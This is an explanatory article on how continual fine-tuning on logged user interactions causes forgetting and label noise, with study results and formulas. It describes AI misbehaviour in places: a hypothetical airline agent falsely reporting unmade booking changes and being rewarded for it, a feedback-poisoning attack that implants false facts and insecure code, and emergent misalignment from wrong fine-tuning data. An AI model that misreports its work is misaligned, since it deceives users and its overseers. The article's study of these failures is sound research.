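# Catastrophic forgetting and label noise in continual fine-tuning on logged data

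## How fine-tuning on logged data works and where it can go wrong

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the program on examples. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage of training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. For most large commercial models, training stops at release. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, according to Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn*.

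In continual fine-tuning on logged data, the operator logs what users asked, what the model did and how the users reacted, trains the model on that log, releases the new version and starts logging again. Each pass through this cycle is called a round.

Repeated fine-tuning on logged data can make a model worse in two ways. Training on new data can erase abilities the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The log also contains failures, and if some are mislabeled as successes, the model learns to repeat them. These labeling errors are called label noise. Each round starts from the weights of the previous round, so damage from either source can carry over.

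### One round, from log to release

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a shopping assistant through simulated days and nights. The assistant was Qwen3, an open model, in versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. It served a simulated customer in WebShop, a simulated online store that researchers use as a benchmark.

During the day, the assistant worked through 30 new shopping tasks. At each turn it wrote a short thought and chose an action, and after each attempt the customer reacted in words. Each attempt therefore left a log entry $(x, y, u)$, where $x$ is the request, $y$ is what the model did, and $u$ is what the user did next. Other work on learning from logs uses nearly the same format. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) uses the user's next message as $u$, while *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses the rest of the conversation,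 which may be empty.

A label is the target answer, grade or reward that training treats as right for an example. In Kongsilp's loop, a judge decided whether each attempt was good enough to learn from. The judge was therefore also the filter, which is any automatic rule or model that decides which logged examples go into training. Attempts the judge approved became training examples. When it rejected one, the assistant usually got one retry. A successful retry also became a training example, along with a record that the second attempt was better than the first.

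At night the training program updated the weights in at most 40 steps, using the day's lessons and the 150 most recent training examples from earlier nights. Reusing old examples this way is called replay and is meant to keep earlier abilities in use. In the morning the new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) was tested on tasks that never appeared in the training data.

Kongsilp's assistant then went back to work with the weights from that night's training, whether they were good or bad. That suits an experiment about decay, but a company that could lose customers will want to test the new weights before releasing them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, runs each new checkpoint of its Composer model through its own tests and releases it only if the results are good. The rest of Cursor's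 round follows the same order: collect interactions, turn them into rewards, change the weights, test, release.

### What happens to the weights

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training requires a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model does better on an example. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise it fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

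$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. A round changes the model only through these steps, and $L$ covers only the examples in the current training set. If none of those examples exercises an old ability, no term in the formula protects that ability.

Methods differ in the loss they use. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, sets out the standard ones. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model imitates given answers, and the loss is the cross-entropy:

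$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss for each token of a training answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training on this loss makes every answer in the training set more probable. SFT cannot mark an answer as bad, so the model learns to imitate failures unless they are left out of the training set.

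Reinforcement learning (RL) can use bad answers too. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a reward $r$, and the update moves the weights along

$$(r - b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, for instance the average reward in the batch. Answers that beat the baseline become likelier and the others become less likely. Since the reward is usually an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want, chasing it too far spoils the model, and many recipes therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The quantity to maximise is then

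$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models leave it out.

The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the old model chose between two answers with equal probability and the new model chooses the first with probability 0.9. The divergence of the new model from the old is then about 0.37, while the divergence of the old from the new is about 0.51. The order of the models therefore matters, despite the common phrase "KL distance".

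Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs: for one request, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Write $g(y)$ for what an answer has gained since the reference model: the logarithm of its probability under the current weights, minus the same logarithm under the reference weights. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [g(y_c) - g(y_r)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains on the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Only the gap counts. In practice, Lambert reports, the probabilities of both answers often fall, the rejected one's further, and some of the lost probability may go to answers that nobody compared. Kongsilp's nightly update combined SFT on the lessons with DPO on the pairs that the retries had produced.

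Fine-tuning also involves choosing which weights to change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0 + BA$ in the notation of *LoRA* (2021), where only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ are trained. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank (the shorter side of each thin matrix) of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Kongsilp's assistant used rank 8 in the top eight layers of the model. Deleting the addition restores the original model exactly, which is useful after a bad training run. But while the addition is in place, it affects every request, including kinds that the training examples didn't cover, so freezing the original weights does not guarantee that the model keeps its old abilities.

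### Yesterday's log comes from another model

In the strict RL sense, on-policy data is what the model generates with its current weights. Off-policy data comes from an older version of the model, another model or a person. Lambert points out that work on preference training often uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include anything generated by the same edition of the model.

Strictly speaking, a log is out of date after the first gradient step, because its entries record what the old weights produced and the weights have since changed. Replay widens this gap between the data and the current model, because the replayed examples come from models several nights old.

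RL can partly correct for using an older model's log by weighting each entry by the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$. If the old model gave an answer 20% of the time and the new one would give it 2% of the time, the entry gets a weight of 0.1. If the percentages are reversed, the weight is 10, and a few such entries can distort the update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, therefore stops pushing an answer further once the ratio has moved a set amount away from 1, for example 0.2. Reweighting cannot show how a customer would react to an answer the old model never gave, which only a fresh log can record. Jackson and colleagues keep their rounds to about five hours partly so that the data stays fully or almost fully on-policy, since stale data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

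### The two faults

Forgetting would happen even if every label were right, and a model that never forgot anything could still learn mistakes.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through training on new data. McCloskey and Cohen first described it in 1989, in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. They trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit additions involving 1 until it got them all right, then on the 17 involving 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the new ones, to 1% within ten, and to zero within 15. People also forget old material when they learn new material, but in an earlier experiment their loss was gradual, hence the word "catastrophic". McCloskey and Cohen suspected that the network forgot because it stored everything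 in a single set of weights, which is also what lets it generalise. Later studies found that some networks relearned the lost material very quickly, so part of it must have survived, and that training beforehand on a broad sample from an orderly domain could make the interference disappear. Large language models have had a great deal of such training, but they still forget during continual fine-tuning, as Kongsilp notes from the more recent literature.

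Label noise means wrong labels, whether the errors are random or systematic. Logs are prone to it because they contain no labels. The entry $(x, y, u)$ records what the model did and what the user did next, but not what the model should have done. Kongsilp observes that most research on continual learning assumes a stream of tasks with the answers attached, whereas a working assistant gets reactions that a person or a program has to interpret. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* notes that an answer may be followed by a correction, a hint of a preference, irrelevant noise or silence. One of Kongsilp's examples is a customer who writes "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" after a failed attempt. A judge that takes the thanks literally would label the attempt a success. The user may also not know whether the model succeeded, for instance when an agent reports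 a booking as changed and the customer cannot see the database. A verified outcome, such as a passed test or a correct database state, avoids the guesswork, but many conversations have no such outcome to check. Labelling a failure as a success does more harm than learning nothing from it, because training then makes the failed behaviour more likely and the next log will contain more of it.

### Why operators run the loop anyway

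Logs are attractive mainly because they record real users, the part of the training environment that developers find hardest to build. Jackson and colleagues explain that a company can simulate a coding assistant's computer fairly well but the person giving it instructions much less well, and live use removes the need to simulate that person. Small models on phones and laptops also offer privacy, because a model that learns overnight on the device can adapt to tasks its makers did not foresee without sending anyone's conversations elsewhere.

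There is evidence that logged data is useful for training. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that shows a model the user's follow-up message, computes how the model would have answered with that information, and trains it towards the better-informed answer. On real conversations from the WildChat collection, this improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following without degrading other capabilities. A good result from one such update doesn't show what weeks of updates would do, and Kongsilp complains that most studies in the field stop after one or a few rounds. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the hope that, over the longer run, a better model will produce better logs, which will improve the model again. The same process can also make a model worse, because a worse model fills the next log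 with worse examples.

People cannot realistically break that circle by hand at scale. A single round at Cursor draws on billions of tokens, far more than any staff could read, so filters have to select the training data. To prevent the damage, this filtering, called automated curation, would have to address both label noise and forgetting. For label noise, it must keep the error share, the fraction of accepted examples whose label is wrong, low enough that the model does not learn the mistakes. It must do so every round, while the model that writes the log keeps changing. Forgetting is harder to address because a filter can only accept or reject what is in the log, and users may rarely call on the abilities most at risk, leaving few examples to accept. A strict filter can make forgetting worse by rejecting some of the few examples that would have kept an old ability in use.

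## Turning logs into training labels

The operator has to infer labels from how users reacted, mainly from ratings, follow-up messages, repeated requests, edits that users keep or undo, and silence.

### Five signals and what they measure

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down comes closest to a ready-made label, but it measures whether someone liked or disliked an answer enough to click, and few people do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using the company's internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The ratings may also miss the worst failures, because users disagree about what the buttons are for. Participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When a problem seemed more serious,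 such as a potentially harmful answer, some looked for another way to report it instead, especially if they saw the thumbs as just a vote.

Follow-up messages are far more common than ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to score the sentiment of each message that followed an answer. About 8% of all turns were positive or negative, 13 times as many as had ratings, and complaints outnumbered praise by roughly seven to one. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs 75% of the time.

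Sentiment is still a poor measure of whether a response was right, since a user can report a serious error calmly. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates users of coding agents, instructs its classifier to consider what the user wrote and what the agent had just done, and not to rely on tone alone. Corrections, refusals and interruptions count as pushback, as do changes of direction prompted by the agent's work. Giving the next step or adding information the agent could not have had does not count. The rule about new information matters for training because an answer can be right for the original request and still need changing once the user adds a fact.

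*The Verification Horizon* (2026) labels a company's logs of senior engineers working with a coding assistant. It treats a rephrased request as an implicit rejection, since the user probably hasn't got what they asked for yet. It treats accepting the result and adding a new requirement as approval. Both readings can be wrong, because people also rephrase requests that were unclear and move on without noticing bugs. The labelling model therefore had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. Excluding opening requests, it labelled 76.6% of the exchanges neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. It separately recorded whether the user's verdict was fair, since people sometimes reject work that followed their instructions.

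Coding tools can also log what happens to the code they produce. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them, and traced which lines the developers later committed, that is, saved to the project. Of all the code the agents produced, 59.4% survived. Survival is stronger evidence than a click because bad code causes problems once committed, but it depends on how carefully the developer looked. When the agent wrote practically all the committed code, known as vibe coding, 65.0% of its output survived, against 55.9% when agent and developer wrote the code together. Yet the vibe-coded commits introduced 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Baumann and colleagues say the higher survival rate may reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny. On these averages, rewarding survival alone would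 have favoured the less secure code.

Many users leave without reacting. Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 English conversations for *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. The conversations came from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for publishing their chats. Claude found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. This is partly because most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no chance to react. In longer conversations, 50% of failures came without an overt sign.

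In the most common failure pattern, the user left without comment. Satisfied users do the same, so the two cases can look identical in the logs. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) lists cues for spotting the failures, such as an unresolved goal or a last answer that doesn't fully meet the user's need. Labeling these conversations with those cues requires judging the answer itself.

### Three kinds of label noise

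Let $z$ be the true label (good or bad) of a logged answer, and let $\tilde z$ be the label the operator infers. The kinds of label noise differ in what the probability of an error, $\tilde z \neq z$, depends on.

With random noise, the probability is the same for every example:

$$P(\tilde z \neq z \mid x, y, z) = \varepsilon$$

A user who accidentally clicks thumbs-down instead of thumbs-up produces this kind of error if such slips are equally likely for all answers.

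With class-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label depends on the true label $z$. Suppose an operator counts every conversation without a complaint as a success. This rule would mislabel few good conversations but most failed ones. On Potts and Sudhof's figures, it would accept about 37,400 good conversations and 49,400 failed ones, so 57% of the accepted conversations would be mislabeled.

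Better models reduce that share. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests again, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. A rule that counts all of these conversations as successes would then mislabel fewer than 10% of them, though it still could not detect the failures.

With input-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label varies with the content of the example. Nam and colleagues found that their sentiment classifier often misclassified pasted error messages as complaints, so debugging conversations were especially likely to be wrongly labeled negative. They reduced the problem by using a second prompt to separate the user's own words from the pasted text, then scoring only the user's words.

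Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but errors that depend on the class or the input can push training in a consistent direction no matter how large the log grows.

### Why reactions mislead systematically

Politeness can make failures look like successes, as when Kongsilp's simulated customers said thanks. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes real messages such as "ok thank you!", which don't show whether the answer was right. Complaints can be just as uninformative. One student told ChatGPT it was wrong because a friend had scored 84 out of 100.

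Users also rate answers whose results they cannot see. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgments against their own values, often with signs of regret. Thumbs-up ratings are therefore a weak check on errors that users have not yet discovered. OpenAI had added thumbs data to its rewards before it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

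Ratings come only from people who choose to give them, and that group can change. *Who's in Charge?* points out that as models improve, complaints about basic failures may become rarer, so other kinds of conversation make up more of what gets rated. A shift in the ratings may then reflect a change in who is rating. Raters can also be asked for more detail. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants gave more and better feedback through an interface with commenting aids, but using it took more mental effort.

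The log also contains no reactions to answers the model did not give. If a user gives a long-winded answer a thumbs-up, we still don't know whether they would have preferred a short one. The Claude findings have the same limitation, because nobody knows how those users would have rated a less distorting reply at the same point. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, collects a little of this missing data by showing people two answers and asking which is better.

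### Does the content of a complaint help?

Users who complain about a response often explain what was wrong with it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether these explanations help to train a model. They used WildChat and LMSYS-chat-1M; the latter is a log from Chatbot Arena, where people mostly come to test models.

Liu and colleagues began by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. The LMSYS figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Most of the feedback was negative. These rates are much higher than Google's 8%, partly because Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. The samples also raised the rates, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset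 of conversations with known feedback and every WildChat conversation had at least two user messages.

Finding feedback automatically was hard. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, detected only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Praise was also risky to learn from, because many of the requests that drew praise in LMSYS came from users trying to make the model break its safety rules, who encouraged it when it complied.

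For the training test, Liu and colleagues took requests whose first answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, in one setting from the request alone and in the other from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations per setting. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench.

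| Model and log | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised scores in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and lowered them in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna finished below the 26.0 it had scored before any fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. The training format encourages such guessing because the new answer addresses a complaint that isn't in the request.

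Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that faulty evaluation has hidden its value. To know exactly what was wrong with each answer, they had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, insert errors into good answers to 500 hard requests, for instance by reversing a logical condition or deleting a crucial detail. Gemini also wrote the feedback that a user might give. Gemini and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the answers with and without that feedback. Feedback raised the share of answers fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

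A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the repairs side by side and often preferred the ones made without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that in real conversations where only the repair made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge chose that repair 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. Repairs made without feedback more often changed the style than the substance. Judges also did worse on errors that a model of similar ability could not fix without help, which are the errors where a user's help is most useful.

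This weakens one part of Liu and colleagues' evidence. They had also used a reward model, a program trained to score answers, to compare the two kinds of rewritten answer. It scored the rewrite that used the complaint higher in only 19% of LMSYS cases when given just the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint. A reward model that misses corrections could produce these results.

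The drop on WildBench is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4 graded trained models on new questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training, although they expect their findings to hold for training. The model that damaged the answers also wrote the feedback on them, so the feedback was far more reliable than a typical user's. For the real conversations, a judge model decided whether a repair had addressed the complaint. Its agreement with human annotators was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

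Don-Yehiya and colleagues also excluded feedback that reflected personal preferences, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations applied to everyone who might ask the same question. An operator who trained on all of it would often teach the model one person's preference as a general rule.

*The Verification Horizon* provides evidence from training, much of which does not depend on an LLM judge. It uses a variant of KTO, a method related to DPO that needs only single answers marked good or bad. The variant makes the parts of a session that users approved more likely and the parts they rejected less likely, and imitates the neutral parts. On SWE-bench Verified, which checks software repairs by running tests, the trained model solved 59.8% of the tasks, compared with 54.2% after ordinary SFT on the same sessions.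 Simply leaving out the rejected parts averaged 37.2% over three such benchmarks, worse than the 41.8% from plain SFT, which ignores the labels. User reactions can therefore improve a model, at least when the users are senior engineers who can inspect the work.

### Learning directly from the follow-up

An operator can also skip the separate label and let the model itself interpret the user's message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes one version of this, called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO).

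1. The training program cuts each conversation into entries $(x, y, u)$, where $x$ is now the whole conversation so far.
2. It runs the logged answer through the model with only $x$ as context and records the probability of each token.
3. It does the same with $u$ added to the prompt, along with a note that this is a future user message and should guide the answer. The paper calls the model with this extra information the hindsight policy.
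4. It compares the two probabilities for each token $y_i$:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, u, y_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

5. It changes the weights so that tokens with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely, now without $u$ in the prompt.

If a token's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 once the model's input includes the follow-up, $A_i$ is about −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence and complains, so the extra words receive negative values. If the user changes the subject instead, for instance by asking what 27 times 4 is after requesting an email, the values are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from the entry.

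When the current model wrote the answers, these updates are on average equivalent to reducing the loss

$$L_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, u, y_{<i})\big)$$

where the bar means that the program holds the hindsight distribution fixed during the update. Older logs only allow an approximation. The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose token probabilities are not available, so the program could not correct for the difference between those models and the one in training.

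*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports results for Qwen3-8B after training on 14,000 conversations (about 50,000 entries). One set of conversations came from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain feedback, and the other was a random sample of WildChat.

| Test | Before training | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
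| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

When the conversations contain feedback, scores rise modestly on all five tests. With random conversations, the gains are smaller and the maths and coding score falls slightly. LLM judges grade AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, while a program can check answers to IFEval and MMLU-Pro, so the small improvements on those two are more reliable evidence. Results also vary by model, and the smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. Ordinary SFT on WildFeedback, which trains the model to imitate the logged answers, did much worse, lowering Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those answers came from weaker models, and users had expressed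 dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

SDPO avoids one source of error because it doesn't use a separate classifier to turn messages into labels. It still depends on the user being right and on the model interpreting the message sensibly. If a user wrongly insists that the answer is A and the model agrees, the update makes A more likely next time. The paper's theoretical result is that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the reward of the user in the conversation, which may differ from correctness. In a test with a simulated user, Qwen3-4B learned one writing style over 250 interactions, then quickly learned the opposite style when the user's preference flipped.

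### Deliberately false feedback

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single user can change a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and ratings. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the attacker can get an unwanted answer and upvote it. When developers train on those ratings, the model becomes more likely to repeat that answer. Hillel and colleagues used this to implant invented facts and false financial news, and to make a model write less secure code.

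Such attacks may be easier when ratings are sparse, because a few determined people can supply much of the data on an obscure subject. Using follow-up messages instead does not remove the risk. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* acknowledges that SDPO cannot by itself tell honest feedback from manipulation, and suggests adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets what users write.

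## What wrong labels do to a model

The effect of wrong labels depends on how common they are, whether they agree with one another, and whether they outnumber the right ones for any particular kind of request. Training can go well with 40% of the labels wrong, but an error rate below 1% can be enough to teach a model a bad habit.

### When the right label still wins

If a task has ten possible answers, only one of them right, and random errors move 40% of the labels to wrong answers, the right answer keeps 60% of the labels and each of the nine wrong answers gets about 4.4%. A model that learns these proportions and always gives its top choice makes no mistakes. With only two possible answers, the same noise leaves a split of 60% to 40%, so the right answer is still the most common label, but by a much smaller margin.

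Label errors that cluster in one kind of request can reverse which response the model favors there. Suppose an airline's agent gets 100 requests to change a booking. It makes 60 of the changes and falsely reports making the other 40. Customers can't see the database, so the false reports please them, and a judge that relies on their reactions accepts 90% of those reports. Real changes come with a fee, which some customers grumble about, and the judge accepts only half. The training set then holds 36 false reports and 30 real changes, so the false report becomes the model's top choice for this kind of request. In a set of 10,000 accepted examples with no other errors, those 36 are only 0.36% of the data.

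A right top choice is not enough for a language model, because it usually samples its answers, picking each token at random according to the probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual SFT loss, pushes those probabilities towards the proportions in the labels. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, derive the forces involved. An example raises the score of its own label with a force of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that label. An example with a different label lowers the same score with a force of $p$. If a fraction $q$ of the labels is right, the forces on the right answer balance when

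$$q\,(1-p) = (1-q)\,p, \quad \text{that is, when } p = q$$

In the ten-answer example, a model at this balance point samples a wrong answer 40% of the time, even though its top choice is always right. Operators can reduce these errors by lowering the sampling temperature, which shifts probability toward the top choice. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's share rises from 60% to about 95% with ten answers, but only to 69% with two. For the airline's agent, lowering the temperature makes the false report more frequent, because it is now the top choice.

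### Shared patterns first, individual errors later

All this assumes that training treats similar requests alike. But a large network can also learn its examples one by one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave every picture in a standard image collection a random label, and ordinary networks still learned to reproduce the labels perfectly. The labels followed no pattern, so the networks must have memorised them.

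In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that networks first fit simple patterns that many examples share, and only later memorise the exceptions. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with 100 random labels added for every correct one, and it still recognised more than 90% of new digits. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, the right digit has about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong one 9.9%. The network could learn from this small difference, but only with plenty of correctly labelled examples.

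The order follows from how gradients add up. Early in training, the correctly labelled examples push the weights in similar directions, while random errors push in many directions and largely cancel. Once the model has learned the shared pattern, the correct examples push less. Suppose it gives 90 correct labels a probability of 0.95 each and ten wrong labels a probability of 0.02 each. By the $1-p$ rule, the 90 correct examples exert a total force of 4.5 and the ten wrong ones a force of 9.8. Further training can reduce the loss on those ten by making the model less confident about all such requests, or by fitting the ten exceptions individually. Each extra pass over the same data gives the model more opportunity to fit the exceptions.

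*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes earlier work that found the same order in BERT, an older language model, which went through phases of fitting, settling and memorisation. Replay also adds passes over old examples, so a failed attempt that Kongsilp's judge wrongly accepted could reappear in training on several later nights.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models while ignoring every training token the model gave a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths tests, compared with 22.7% after ordinary SFT. They had not added any wrong labels on purpose, so this is only indirect evidence that label errors caused the lower score. Ordinary SFT did better on puzzles of a kind the model had never seen, perhaps because an unlikely token can be what the training is supposed to teach rather than a mistake.

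### Fine-tuning with a known share of errors

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* flipped some of the positive and negative labels on 10,000 Yelp reviews, then trained three models to predict the labels, with three passes over the data. The models were GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The table shows their accuracy on 1,000 correctly labelled reviews.

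| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Typing errors in the reviews themselves did almost nothing, leaving every model within half a point of its clean score.

The scores in the 40% column reflect more than the share of wrong labels. Llama-2's score depended heavily on the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. Three more runs with the same share of flipped labels scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, ranging from no damage to complete collapse. It also mattered which labels were wrong. GPT-2 scored 75.5% when the flipped examples were chosen for their influence on the model, and 82.3% when the same number were flipped at random.

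Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, asked the question for open-ended advice. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o for one pass on 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law, and varied the share of wrong ones. A judge model then graded answers to about 100 new questions in the same field. These are the percentages it graded poor or dangerous after training on obviously wrong answers:

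| Share of wrong answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

These figures don't show the "dramatic drop" in performance that the paper's conclusion warns of with just 10% wrong data. The models trained on 10% wrong answers did about as well as the original GPT-4o, which had 4% poor or dangerous answers in code and none elsewhere. The number of top grades did drop. In finance, 89 of the original model's answers were excellent, against 16 after training with 10% wrong answers. But the number was 17 with 50% wrong answers, so the cause probably wasn't the errors and may have been the style of the training answers. Ouyang and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on correct answers alone, which would have helped to settle this.

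The voting account predicts the steep rise beyond 50%. The evaluation also ran at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. This test can miss wrong answers that the model has learned as less likely alternatives, which users would still see when the operator samples at a higher temperature.

### Wrong answers that change behaviour elsewhere

The damage can also spread beyond the fine-tuning task. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

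Ordinary bad advice can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than absurd ones, and they are also harder to catch when filtering a log. RL had the same effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Wang and colleagues traced much of the change to one pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

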